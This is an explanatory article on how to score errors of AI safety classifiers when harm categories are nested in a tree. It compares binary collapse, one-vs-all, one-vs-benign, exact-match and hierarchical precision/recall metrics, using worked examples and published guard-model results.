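# Scoring safety classifier errors when harm categories are nested in a hierarchy

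## What does a safety classifier predict, and how can it be wrong?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a prompt, a response or an image is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use one to check the user's request before the language model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Many guard models also name the type of harm, such as weapons or hate speech. Developers often arrange these types in a tree, called a harm taxonomy, with broad classes at the top and specific harms at the bottom.

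A classifier that predicts the type of harm can make more kinds of mistakes than one that predicts only whether a request is harmful. It may miss a request for bomb-making instructions, or it may flag the request but assign it to the wrong category. Scoring the classifier requires deciding how much each mistake should count. Researchers do this in several ways, and these methods can rank the same classifiers differently.

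### What goes in and what comes out

NVIDIA's model card *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a safety classifier that takes a user's prompt and, optionally, an image, the assistant's reply and a custom policy. It returns separate verdicts on the prompt and the reply, because the assistant may refuse a harmful request. In one of the card's examples, a user asks how to steal money and the assistant declines to help. The expected output marks the prompt unsafe and the reply safe, with the category Illegal Activity. When the assistant instead offers a plan for the robbery, the expected output marks both unsafe and adds the category Fraud/Deception.

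Safety classifiers differ more in their outputs than in their inputs. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, from a default list of fourteen. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns an overall true-or-false flag, plus a true-or-false answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The guard in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) returns only a score. The operator sends the content with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it promotes violence, and gets back a number between 0 and 1, which counts as a yes above 0.5. To find the type of harm, the operator has to ask about one category at a time. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the binary verdict with five ordered levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and adds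 a continuous risk score and a harm category.

The decision rule is the procedure that turns scores or probabilities into a label. One of the simplest is a threshold of 0.5. Two developers can run the same model with different decision rules and get different errors.

A label is right or wrong only relative to a policy, and the same classifier can be run under different policies. The guard in Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) takes the policy as part of its input, written as a list of rules in ordinary language. "Safe" may then be the correct answer for a real risk that no active rule covers.

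### Why developers want the type

A verdict is enough to block a request, but the harm type helps a team explain, route and audit decisions. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed system usually has to tell the user why it refused. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another open guard model, calls a binary decision "not sufficient for deployment". In its example, an application might automatically block a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but send a lower-confidence request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Types also let a team audit its errors one harm at a time. OpenAI similarly recommends using the flag for a first decision and the categories for logging, routing, audit trails and review queues.

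If the application in the routing example handles categories differently, a cyber-abuse prompt with the wrong label may go to a review queue when the operator meant to block it. If the application blocks every prompt classified as unsafe, the mislabeled prompt is still blocked, but the explanation and the logs contain the wrong category.

Some evidence suggests that types also help with the verdict. Ghosh and colleagues found that their classifier separated safe from unsafe content better when its instructions listed fine-grained categories as well as the core ones. They attribute this to one of the test sets, which contains many risks, such as phishing and malware, that the core list leaves out. By that explanation, the improvement comes from covering more risks at least as much as from describing them in more detail.

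### How the types nest

Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral with a tree of harm categories they drew up, which is unusually regular and so useful for defining terms. It has 12 broad classes, 26 subcategories and 52 leaves, which are the most specific categories. Physical Violence and Kidnapping are leaves, and they are siblings because they share a parent, Direct Violence, the category directly above them. Direct Violence is under the broad class Physical Harm. A leaf's ancestors are all the categories above it, and content that belongs to the leaf also belongs to each of them, so a kidnapping plan is also Direct Violence and Physical Harm.

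The lowest common ancestor of two categories is the most specific category that contains both. For Kidnapping and Physical Violence, it is Direct Violence. For Kidnapping and Conventional Weapons, a leaf in another subcategory, it is Physical Harm.

Calvi and colleagues designed sibling categories not to overlap, so that each piece of content has exactly one correct leaf. They separated categories by type of harm, not severity. Other taxonomies are messier. Aegis 2.0, a dataset that Ghosh and colleagues built at NVIDIA, has 12 top-level hazards and 9 fine-grained subcategories. Annotators who found no fitting category chose "Other" and could describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers later sorted those descriptions into the nine subcategories, which include Malware and Manipulation, rather than splitting the 12 hazards. An item can also have several categories.

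*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, groups harms first by the setting in which they occur. For example, its social media domain contains the risk category of child sexual exploitation, which contains a rule against posting, soliciting or sharing child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated depictions. The benchmark has more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules across eight domains.

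Harm taxonomies vary widely in size. The built-in policy of Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) divides 9 dimensions of risk into 28 categories, while *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses 16 top-level categories, 126 mid-level categories and 854 leaves. Of the eight earlier image-and-text datasets that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, five have two levels and three have only one, so those three have no nesting.

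Developers also disagree about where safe content belongs. Shieldstral's tree doesn't include it. Stepanov and Smechov make "safe and benign" a top-level category next to the harms, and *SingGuard* likewise makes safe content a sibling of violence and sexual content.

How a taxonomy arranges its categories determines what kind of error a wrong label is. Suppose a classifier labels sexual content about a child as ordinary sexual content. In Llama Guard's flat list of fourteen categories, it has confused two that are no closer to each other than any other pair. Aegis 2.0 also lists Sexual and Sexual Minor side by side. OpenAI places its category for minors inside the sexual category, so there the label is correct but too broad. In Shieldstral's tree, child sexual abuse and adult sexual content are separate subcategories of Sexual Abuse, each with its own leaves, so a classifier that picks an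 adult leaf has picked a cousin of the correct one. Any score that uses the tree to measure the size of an error therefore depends on how the tree was drawn, even when the classifier makes the same mistake.

### Five kinds of error

The small tree below is enough to show the errors. It is a simplified adaptation of Shieldstral's Physical Harm and Sexual Abuse classes, with safe content added as a separate branch. The numbers are item counts from an imaginary test set of 1,000.

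```
All content (1,000)
├── Safe (800)
└── Unsafe (200)
    ├── Physical harm (100)
    │   ├── Violence (50)
    │   └── Weapons (50)
    └── Sexual abuse (100)
        ├── Adult sexual content (50)
        └── Child sexual abuse (50)
```

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Harmful content gets the label Safe | A request for help building a gun, labelled Safe |
| False alarm | Safe content gets a harmful label | Advice on how to "kill it" in the market, labelled Violence |
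| Sibling confusion | Harmful content gets the label of a sibling of its true type | The gun request, labelled Violence |
| Cross-branch confusion | Harmful content gets a harm type from a different broad class | The gun request, labelled Adult sexual content |
| Over-general label | The label is correct but less specific than the true type | The gun request, labelled Physical harm, or just Unsafe |

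Calling an over-general label an error is a little harsh, since the label is not false. A guard with only a binary output gives an over-general label to every harmful item it catches. HaloGuard's developers deliberately chose general labels. They wrote 2,940 subcategories to generate training data, then trained the model to produce one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a broader policy category.

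Larger trees also allow mistakes that fall between the rows of the table. In Shieldstral's tree, a classifier can confuse Kidnapping with Conventional Weapons, which share a broad class but not a parent. When an item has several types, a classifier can also get some right and miss the rest.

All of these definitions assume a correct label to compare against, and that label is often unreliable. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 agreed about 74% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran three guard models on the same requests and responses and found that the models often classified them differently. The HaloGuard developers reviewed their model's remaining failures and concluded that most of the harms it appeared to miss were mistakes in the benchmarks. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it is not far-fetched given how often the Aegis annotators disagreed.

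### Precision, recall and F1

The usual scores for a guard model come from counting. Choose a label to look for, the "positive" label, which for a guard is normally "unsafe". Let TP be the number of items that are positive and that the classifier labels positive (true positives), FP the number it labels positive wrongly, and FN the number of positives it fails to label. Then

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the classifier's positive labels that are right;
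- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real positives that the classifier finds;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With "unsafe" as the positive label, every missed harm lowers recall and every false alarm lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, also reports specificity, the share of safe content that a classifier allows. The false positive rate is the share of safe content that it flags. NVIDIA estimated its own model's false positive rate on three ordinary image-question tests, assuming they contain nothing harmful. The model flagged about 3% of one, 6% of another and 0.1% of the third.

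Two classifiers with nearly the same F1 score can make very different kinds of errors. On Kang and colleagues' test items about streaming platforms, the guard models WildGuard and MDJudge 2 have F1 scores of 76.0 and 75.9, but their recalls are 87.8% and 76.9%. WildGuard missed about an eighth of the harmful items, while MDJudge 2 missed nearly a quarter. MDJudge 2 still has a similar F1 score because a larger share of the items it flagged were harmful.

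One can also compute the same quantities for a single type, such as Violence, by making it the positive label instead of "unsafe" and treating everything else as negative. If the classifier labels a Weapons item as Violence, the mistake counts twice, as a false positive for Violence and a false negative for Weapons.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical classifiers label the same 1,000 items. Each labels all 800 safe items correctly and mislabels 20 of the 200 harmful items, 5 from each harmful leaf. They differ only in the wrong labels they give those 20 items.

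Classifiers A, B and C each mislabel the same 20 harmful items, 5 from each of four categories: Violence, Weapons, Adult sexual content and Child sexual abuse. Classifier A labels all 20 safe. Classifier B gives each item its sibling's label, swapping Violence with Weapons and Adult sexual content with Child sexual abuse. Classifier C gives each item a leaf label from the other branch, swapping Violence with Adult sexual content and Weapons with Child sexual abuse.

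| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe items labelled correctly | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Harmful items with the correct leaf | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Missed harm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sibling confusion | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Cross-branch confusion | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Exact-label accuracy | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Exact-label accuracy is the share of items that receive the right label, here 980 out of 1,000. It is a flat score, meaning it ignores the tree and treats all wrong labels alike. The example is artificial because a real guard makes several kinds of error at once, raises false alarms, and handles a different mix of traffic. But since A, B and C make the same number of errors, any difference between them on another score must come from how that score treats the kind of error.

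The three classifiers' errors would have quite different effects in an application that blocks whatever its classifier labels harmful. Each classifier gets the same 5 Weapons items wrong, including a request for help building a gun. With A, that request would reach the chatbot. With B, the application would block it and tell the user that the request was violent. With C, the application would also block it, but would cite child sexual abuse. That explanation would be bizarre to someone who asked about guns, and alarming to have in their account history.

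Most people would rank A last if the purpose is to keep harmful requests away from the chatbot. The order of B and C is less clear because both stop all 200 harmful items, and it may depend on whether anyone acts on the type of harm. How far apart should the three classifiers' scores be, and what in the tree or outside it could justify the distance?

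## How do safety benchmarks count a wrong harm type?

Most published scores for guard models are the same for classifier B, which confuses sibling harms, and classifier C, which confuses harms from different branches. Classifier A, which labels 20 harmful items Safe, can score lower than, the same as or higher than B and C, depending on the scoring rule.

Choosing a rule is awkward partly because guard models and test sets rarely use the same list of harms. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Llama Guard* when they compared the first version of Meta's guard with older moderation tools. For instance, Google's Perspective API, which screens online comments, had no category for self-harm, and other categories matched only loosely. Pairing categories by hand would have been subjective, so the researchers used three rules instead: binary collapse, one-vs-all and one-vs-benign.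 Later guard papers mostly use these or close variants.

### Binary collapse

The simplest rule reduces every output to safe or unsafe. For a tool that gives each harm category its own score, Inan and colleagues take the highest one:

overall score = max(score for category 1, …, score for category *n*)

Suppose a classifier gives the gun request from the worked example 0.7 for Violence and 0.2 for Weapons. The overall score is 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.5 the request is correctly counted as unsafe. Swapping the two scores would leave the overall score at 0.7, so the result doesn't depend on whether the highest-scoring category is the right one.

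Under this rule, B and C score 1.00 on precision, recall and F1. A finds 180 of the 200 harmful items, for a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. This ranking makes sense if the classifier only has to block harmful items. But confusing sibling categories doesn't lower the score, and neither does labelling a gun request as child sexual abuse.

Some guards have labels between safe and unsafe, so researchers must decide whether to count those labels as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 text samples. The researchers counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which gave it a recall of 84%, the highest of the 14. Counting the label as safe would have lowered its recall to 47%, ranking it tenth, but raised its precision from 69% to 89%.

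A classifier can also collapse harm categories into a safe-or-unsafe verdict internally. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that predicts whether a text is safe and, separately, which of 14 harm categories apply. If it detects any category, it changes a safe verdict to unsafe. This override raised the model's average F1 on five sets of prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 points on a set of unambiguous safety tests but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, where the override caused more false alarms. The categories therefore affect the published result only by changing safe verdicts to unsafe, and the change is the same whether or not the detected category is correct.

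### One-vs-all

One-vs-all is the usual way to score one type of harm at a time, with all other harms among the negatives. Inan and colleagues did this for Llama Guard by running it once per category, such as violence or weapons, with only that category in its instructions.

In the worked example, B labels 45 of the 50 Violence items correctly and the other 5 as Weapons, so its recall for Violence is 45/50, or 0.90. It also labels 5 Weapons items as Violence, so its precision is 45/50, or 0.90. C has the same scores, but its false positives come from Adult sexual content. A also misses 5 Violence items, but it never applies the Violence label wrongly, so its precision is 1.00.

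That gives A an F1 of 0.95 for Violence, while B and C get 0.90. The same happens for the other three harms. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, ranks A first because it counts a wrong harm type twice and a missed harm once.

Including Safe as a fifth category does not fix the problem. A then has a macro-F1 of about 0.96 and the other two have 0.92, because 20 wrongly admitted items make little difference to a category with 800 correct ones. Anyone choosing by macro-F1 alone would still pick A, which lets the gun request through.

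The false positive rate also means something different under one-vs-all. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image guard, warns that its per-class rate is not the rate at which the model flags safe images. In the worked example, B gives the Violence label to 5 of the 950 items that are not Violence, so its false positive rate for Violence is about 0.5%, although it never flags a safe item.

One-vs-all scoring can also penalize a classifier because its taxonomy differs from the benchmark's. Llama Guard scored lower on the individual categories of OpenAI's moderation set than on the overall verdict. Inan and colleagues explain that they penalized it for naming the wrong category even when it had correctly called the content unsafe. OpenAI's list separates hate, threatening hate and violence, but Llama Guard's training data put violence and hate in a single category, so the model probably could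 not have learned to separate them from its training labels.

### One-vs-benign

The older moderation tools return scores for a fixed list of categories, so they could not be given a new question for each one. Inan and colleagues saw no straightforward way to match those lists to other taxonomies. When they tested the tools on Violence, they therefore kept the violent and safe items and dropped items that belonged to another harm.

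In the worked example, this removes all 50 Weapons items and all 100 Sexual abuse items. B's false positives disappear because there are no Weapons items left for it to label Violence. The 5 Violence items that it labeled Weapons remain, and they count as misses if a hit requires the Violence label but as hits if any unsafe label is enough.

| Scoring rule for Violence | Classifier | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
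|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all | A | 45 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One-vs-all | B | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One-vs-benign, only the Violence label counts | A | 45 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One-vs-benign, only the Violence label counts | B | 45 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One-vs-benign, any unsafe label counts | A | 45 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One-vs-benign, any unsafe label counts | B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

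C's numbers are the same as B's in every row. One-vs-benign scores a missed harm and a sibling confusion the same under the stricter definition of a hit, and under the looser definition it is binary collapse applied to one harm at a time.

Inan and colleagues caution that the one-vs-benign method "can produce optimistic results" because it may remove hard negatives, meaning items that resemble the target harm without belonging to it. Items from sibling categories are likely to be hard negatives. For example, a Weapons item is much easier to mistake for Violence than a cake recipe is, but one-vs-benign drops the Weapons item and keeps the recipe.

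The paper's comparison by category scores Llama Guard under one-vs-all and its competitors under one-vs-benign. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarize precision and recall over all thresholds, with 1 as the best value. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scores 0.798, OpenAI's moderation service 0.035 and Perspective 0.054. One-vs-benign drops negatives, which can raise a tool's precision but never lower it, so the difference in rules favors the competitors and cannot explain Llama Guard's lead. The test set probably explains some of that lead, because its labels follow Llama Guard's taxonomy and neither competitor had a weapons category.

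### Exact match over several policies

A guard that reads written policies can check the same text against several of them at once. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models built for this, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of the test inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%. Both have an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's older moderation set.

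The scoring rule could account for much of the gap, though not all of it, because the two tests also use different content. If a model judged each of 15 policies correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only 46% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.

Suppose each leaf in the worked example has its own policy. When B labels the gun request Violence, it gives two wrong answers, a yes for Violence and a no for Weapons. When A labels the request Safe, it gives only one. Exact match counts one failed item in both cases, so all three classifiers score 98%, the same as their exact-label accuracy. If a benchmark scored the 4,000 separate answers instead, A would have 20 wrong and B and C would have 40 each. Exact match avoids counting a wrong harm type twice, but it treats an item with one wrong answer the same as an item with every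 answer wrong.

Exact match may reveal differences that a binary score hides. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beats the general-purpose model it was built from by nearly 14 points on exact match, but by only 2.5 points of F1 on the moderation set. OpenAI's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, beats the same safeguard model by about 6 points on exact match but is statistically tied with it on F1. Two classifiers with similar F1 scores may therefore differ considerably in how well they apply particular policies, although the harder test content could explain some of the difference.

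### Scoring each level separately

Another approach scores each level of the hierarchy separately. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-processing competition on detecting online sexism that did this. The organizers collected 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab. Systems had to decide whether a post was sexist (Task A), which of four categories of sexism it belonged to (Task B), and which of 11 finer types it was (Task C). For example, threats of harm and incitement to harm are separate types in Task C but belong to the same category in Task B. The organizers computed macro-F1 for each task.

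Scoring each level separately can distinguish B from C. Both score 0.90 on leaves, but B is perfect on broad classes, because Violence and Weapons are both Physical harm. C still scores 0.90 on broad classes, because it puts 10 Physical harm items under Sexual abuse and 10 Sexual abuse items under Physical harm.

Tasks B and C contained only sexist posts, so "not sexist" was not an available answer. In a thread that vitthal (2022) opened on the competition's forum, Kirk confirmed that the organizers calculated the type scores over sexist posts alone. They released the test posts for Task A first because the posts for the other tasks would have given away its answers. A contestant like classifier A would have lost points in Task A for its 20 missed items, and would then have had to guess a type for each of them. Its type scores would have depended on those guesses, which a deployed filter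 would never make.

Type scores computed over harmful items alone also exclude false alarms. If B labeled 100 of the safe items Violence as well, its one-vs-all precision for Violence would fall from 0.90 to 0.30, because only 45 of its 150 Violence labels would be right. Its precision over harmful items alone would stay at 0.90.

The best scores were 0.87 in Task A, 0.73 in Task B and 0.56 in Task C, each from a different team. The decline reflects the growing number of options as well as any confusion between related types. Uniform guessing scored 0.45, 0.24 and 0.06 on the three tasks. Macro-F1 also gives rare types as much weight as common ones, so the penalty for confusing two sibling types depends on how many examples of each the organizers found. The test set had 14 posts with condescending explanations and 205 with descriptive attacks, so one mislabelled post lowered recall by about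 7 percentage points for the former type and half a point for the latter.

When Ghosh and colleagues tested the guard they trained on Aegis 2.0, they grouped the categories into broader themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the same theme as the true label. They justify this by arguing that safety categories often overlap. Profane content, for instance, may also be hate speech. Their guard reached 92% on OpenAI's moderation set under this scoring. If the two broad classes in the worked example served as themes, B would get 100% on the harmful items and C would get 90%.

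A theme-level score gives full credit when a classifier mistakes one sibling category for another. This seems fair for profanity and hate speech, since annotators could reasonably choose either. It is much harder to defend for Adult sexual content and Child sexual abuse, which are siblings in the worked example.

### What recent guard papers report

Headline results in 2025 and 2026 usually use binary collapse. Harsh and colleagues use it for all 14 guards, and the main results in Ghosh and colleagues are also binary. Zaratiana and colleagues report only binary scores, although their model predicts 14 categories. The average F1 scores in *Shieldstral*, 84.9% on text and 83.8% on images, both come from yes-or-no answers. A separate test in that paper, built from pairs of siblings, does count the sibling harm as a negative.

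A benchmark may report results by harm category but score only whether a guard marks text as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues report recall for eight kinds of harm, but they count any unsafe verdict as a hit. EthicalEye has the highest recall on profanity of all 14 guards, at 92%, even though it can only classify text as harmful or not. These recall figures can show which harms a guard misses (threats were the hardest, with an average recall of 43%), but they don't measure whether it can distinguish a threat from harassment.

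Papers that score the predicted type tend to use flat F1. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 types of harm. They report F1 for the unsafe verdict and, on unsafe items only, macro-F1 and micro-F1 for the types. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all types before calculating F1, so common types count for more. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 90.5% for the verdict and a macro-F1 of 68.8% for the types.

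Without fine-tuning, the same model scores 69.9% on the verdict and 3.9% on macro-F1 for the harm types. Mo and colleagues attribute the poor type scores of untuned guards to the difficulty of adapting them to an unfamiliar taxonomy, so a macro-F1 that low does not mean the model can barely tell one kind of harm from another. The two scores can also rank models differently. Among the untuned models, Qwen3Guard 8B scores higher than ShieldGemma 9B on the verdict (80.2% to 75.6%) but lower on macro-F1 for the types (26.6% to 40.8%).

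Reporting both binary and type scores is better than reporting either alone. In the worked example, the binary F1 would show A's missed harms, and the type F1 would show the wrong labels from B and C. Neither score would distinguish B from C. Mo and colleagues group their 15 harm types into five domains, such as Cybersecurity and Physical Harm, and train a specialized guard for each domain. Their overall type scores ignore this small hierarchy and penalize a confusion within a domain as much as one between domains.

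A flat type score doesn't show which harm types a classifier confuses. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful Arabic prompts with a macro-F1 of 0.886 over seven types. Its three weakest types are harm to others, bullying and harassment, with F1 scores between 0.815 and 0.848. Bullying and harassment look like siblings in a hierarchy, and the classifier may be confusing them with each other. It may equally be mistaking bullying for an unrelated type, and the F1 scores would look the same. Only a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true type receives each predicted label, could distinguish these cases.

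The other paper, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), reports a macro-F1 of 0.556 for Llama Guard 3 8B over seven types, with individual scores from 0.38 to 0.78. Models of very different sizes and designs are weak on the same three types, which, according to the paper, suggests that the category definitions are more at fault than the models' capacity. If that is right, some apparent classifier errors come from ambiguity in the taxonomy, and a flat score still counts them as full errors.

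Some benchmarks don't score the lower levels of their taxonomy. Wang and colleagues divide 15 harm categories into 55 subcategories, which they use to find and select images. The guard they train predicts only the 15 broader categories, so it cannot confuse two subcategories of the same parent.

A hierarchical score gives partial credit according to how much of the predicted path through the tree is correct. OpenAI, Ghosh et al., Mo et al., Harsh et al., Zaratiana et al. and *Shieldstral* do not report one in their evaluations. Ghosh et al.'s theme-level accuracy comes closest, but it gives either full credit or none. Other guard papers may use a hierarchical score, but it is clearly not standard practice.

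One likely reason is the test data. Ghosh and colleagues point out that widely used datasets such as ToxicChat label only whether content is harmful, so there is no type to compare a prediction with. Developers who want an average over many public benchmarks can therefore score only the binary verdict. Habit may be the other reason, because researchers in a neighboring field adopted a hierarchical score without much trouble. According to *UkrMeme* (2026), a paper on persuasion techniques in Ukrainian memes, the official SemEval metric for that kind of task is a hierarchical F1.

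## How do hierarchical precision and recall give partial credit?

Hierarchical precision, recall and F1 (hP, hR and hF) compare the predicted and true labels, together with everything above them in the tree. If a classifier labels a Weapons item as Violence, it gets credit for choosing the right broad class even though the leaf is wrong.

Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili proposed hierarchical precision and recall in their 2005 paper *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, for a system that read biomedical articles and assigned gene functions from a large hierarchy. One of their datasets had 3,305 articles and 1,025 categories on 12 levels, so the system had few examples of each category to learn from. It was bound to pick many labels that were close to the right one, and flat scores counted those the same as labels that were far off.

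### From labels to sets of nodes

The calculation first replaces each label with a set containing the label and all its ancestors except the root. Kiritchenko and colleagues leave out the root as uninformative because every item belongs to it. In the worked example, Violence becomes {Unsafe, Physical harm, Violence}, and Safe becomes {Safe} because only the root is above it.

Let T be the set for the true label and P the set for the predicted label. For a single item,

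- hP = (nodes in both T and P) / (nodes in P), the share of the predicted nodes that are right;
- hR = (nodes in both T and P) / (nodes in T), the share of the true nodes that the classifier found;
- hF = 2 × hP × hR / (hP + hR), which equals 2 × (nodes in both) / (nodes in T + nodes in P).

Suppose a classifier labels a Violence item as Weapons. The predicted set is {Unsafe, Physical harm, Weapons}, which shares two of its three nodes with the true set. Both hP and hR are 2/3, so hF is 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for every label except Child sexual abuse, which scores the same as Adult sexual content.

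| Label given to a Violence item | Predicted set | Shared nodes | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (correct) | Unsafe, Physical harm, Violence | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Physical harm (parent) | Unsafe, Physical harm | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Weapons (sibling) | Unsafe, Physical harm, Weapons | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sexual abuse (wrong broad class) | Unsafe, Sexual abuse | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
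| Adult sexual content (cross-branch) | Unsafe, Sexual abuse, Adult sexual content | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Safe (missed harm) | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Much of this order follows from requirements that Kiritchenko and colleagues set out in advance. A wrong label in the right part of the tree should score higher than one in an unrelated part, so Weapons scores higher than Adult sexual content. Moving one level down should raise the score if the move is correct and lower it if it is wrong, so Physical harm scores higher than both Unsafe and Weapons. Confusing two siblings near the top should lower the score more than confusing two siblings near the bottom, and confusing Safe with Unsafe, which are siblings at the very top, scores zero.

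These requirements are intuitions about what a good score should do. Stein, Jaques and Valiati (2018), in *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings*, object that Kiritchenko and colleagues gave no experimental results showing that the new measures were better than the old ones. Such an experiment would probably need an outside judgment of which errors are worse, which is the hard part for safety classifiers.

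### When guessing pays

The requirements compare a wrong leaf with its own parent but not with labels higher up, so they allow the false label Weapons to score 0.67 in the table while the true label Unsafe scores 0.50. A classifier that detects a harmful request but can't identify the type would therefore score higher by naming a wrong sibling than by answering Unsafe.

If all four harmful leaves are equally likely, even guessing a leaf at random scores better on average than predicting Unsafe. The guess is correct a quarter of the time, a sibling of the correct leaf a quarter of the time, and in the wrong branch half the time. Its expected hF is therefore 0.58, compared with 0.50 for Unsafe. The same thing happens one level down. If a classifier has narrowed the category to Physical harm, but Violence and Weapons are equally likely, picking one of the two at random has an expected hF of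 0.83, compared with 0.80 for predicting Physical harm.

Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*, give a less extreme example of the same effect. A text has a 75% chance of belonging to a broad class, whose three leaves have probabilities of 35%, 20% and 20%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier returns only the broad class, which gives an expected hF of 0.50. Adding the 35% leaf raises the expected hF to 0.55, even though that leaf is probably wrong.

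Plaud and colleagues treat this as an argument against the 0.5 threshold, which is sound if the goal is to maximize hF. But it is also a reason not to make hF the goal for a guard model. A developer could take a guard that only outputs "unsafe", attach a random harm type to every flag and report a higher score on the harmful items, even though the reviewers who received those flags would be worse off.

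### Two ways to average

The scores so far are for single items. There are two common ways to extend them to a whole test set, and they treat missed harm quite differently.

Kiritchenko and colleagues pool the counts, adding up the shared, predicted and true nodes over all items before dividing. The *Metrics* documentation page for HiClass, a software library for hierarchical classification, gives the same pooled formulas. Plaud and colleagues instead define hF for each item and average the results, as the table above would suggest.

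In the worked example, the 800 safe items have one true node each and the 200 harmful items have three each, for a total of 1,400 true nodes. Classifier A labels 20 harmful items Safe, B gives the same 20 a sibling's label, and C gives them a leaf from the other branch.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted nodes | 1,360 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Shared nodes | 1,340 | 1,380 | 1,360 |
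| Pooled hP | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Pooled hR | 0.957 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Pooled hF | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Per-item hF | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

Both averages rank B first, which flat accuracy could not do. But pooled hF barely separates A (0.9710) from C (0.9714), even though one let 20 harmful requests through and the other stopped every one.

This happens because a Safe label has only one node. When A labels a Violence item Safe, it misses three true nodes and adds one wrong one, for four errors. When C labels the item Adult sexual content, it misses two true nodes (Physical harm and Violence) and adds two wrong ones (Sexual abuse and Adult sexual content), which is also four errors. Over 20 items, each classifier makes 80 node errors. C's only advantage is 20 correct Unsafe nodes, which make little difference next to the 1,340 correct nodes A already has.

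That near tie depends on the depth of the tree. With one more level of harm categories above the leaves, a missed harm would produce five node errors, a cross-branch confusion would produce six, and A would score better than C.

Per-item averaging avoids this by scoring each item before any counts are pooled. Each missed harm scores 0 and each cross-branch confusion scores 0.33. Across all items, the gap between A and C is still only 0.007, because 800 of them are correctly labelled safe items. On the 200 harmful items alone, per-item hF is 0.900 for A and 0.933 for C, while the pooled scores are almost equal, at 0.931 and 0.933.

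Pooling has a similar effect on false alarms. Labelling a safe item Violence adds three wrong nodes and misses one, while labelling it only Unsafe adds one and misses one. The more specific false alarm produces twice as many node errors, even though the user sees the same refusal and per-item hF is 0 in both cases.

### Weighting precision and recall

hF gives precision and recall equal weight, but it doesn't have to. Cerri, Pappa and colleagues, in *An Extensive Evaluation of Decision Tree-Based Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Methods*, compared ten performance measures on 12 datasets and recommended hP and hR. They advise reading the two together or combining them with the general formula

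hFβ = (β² + 1) × hP × hR / (β² × hP + hR)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. Kiritchenko and colleagues used β = 1.

Raising β lowers A's score relative to C's because A's node errors are mostly omissions, but it also has a drawback.

| β | "Unsafe" for one Violence item | Sibling for one Violence item | Pooled score, A | Pooled score, C |
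|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.963 | 0.971 |

With β = 2, A drops clearly below C, but the correct label Unsafe scores even further below the wrong sibling. With β = 0.5, Unsafe scores above the wrong sibling, but the pooled score ranks A, which misses harm, above C, which only misnames it.

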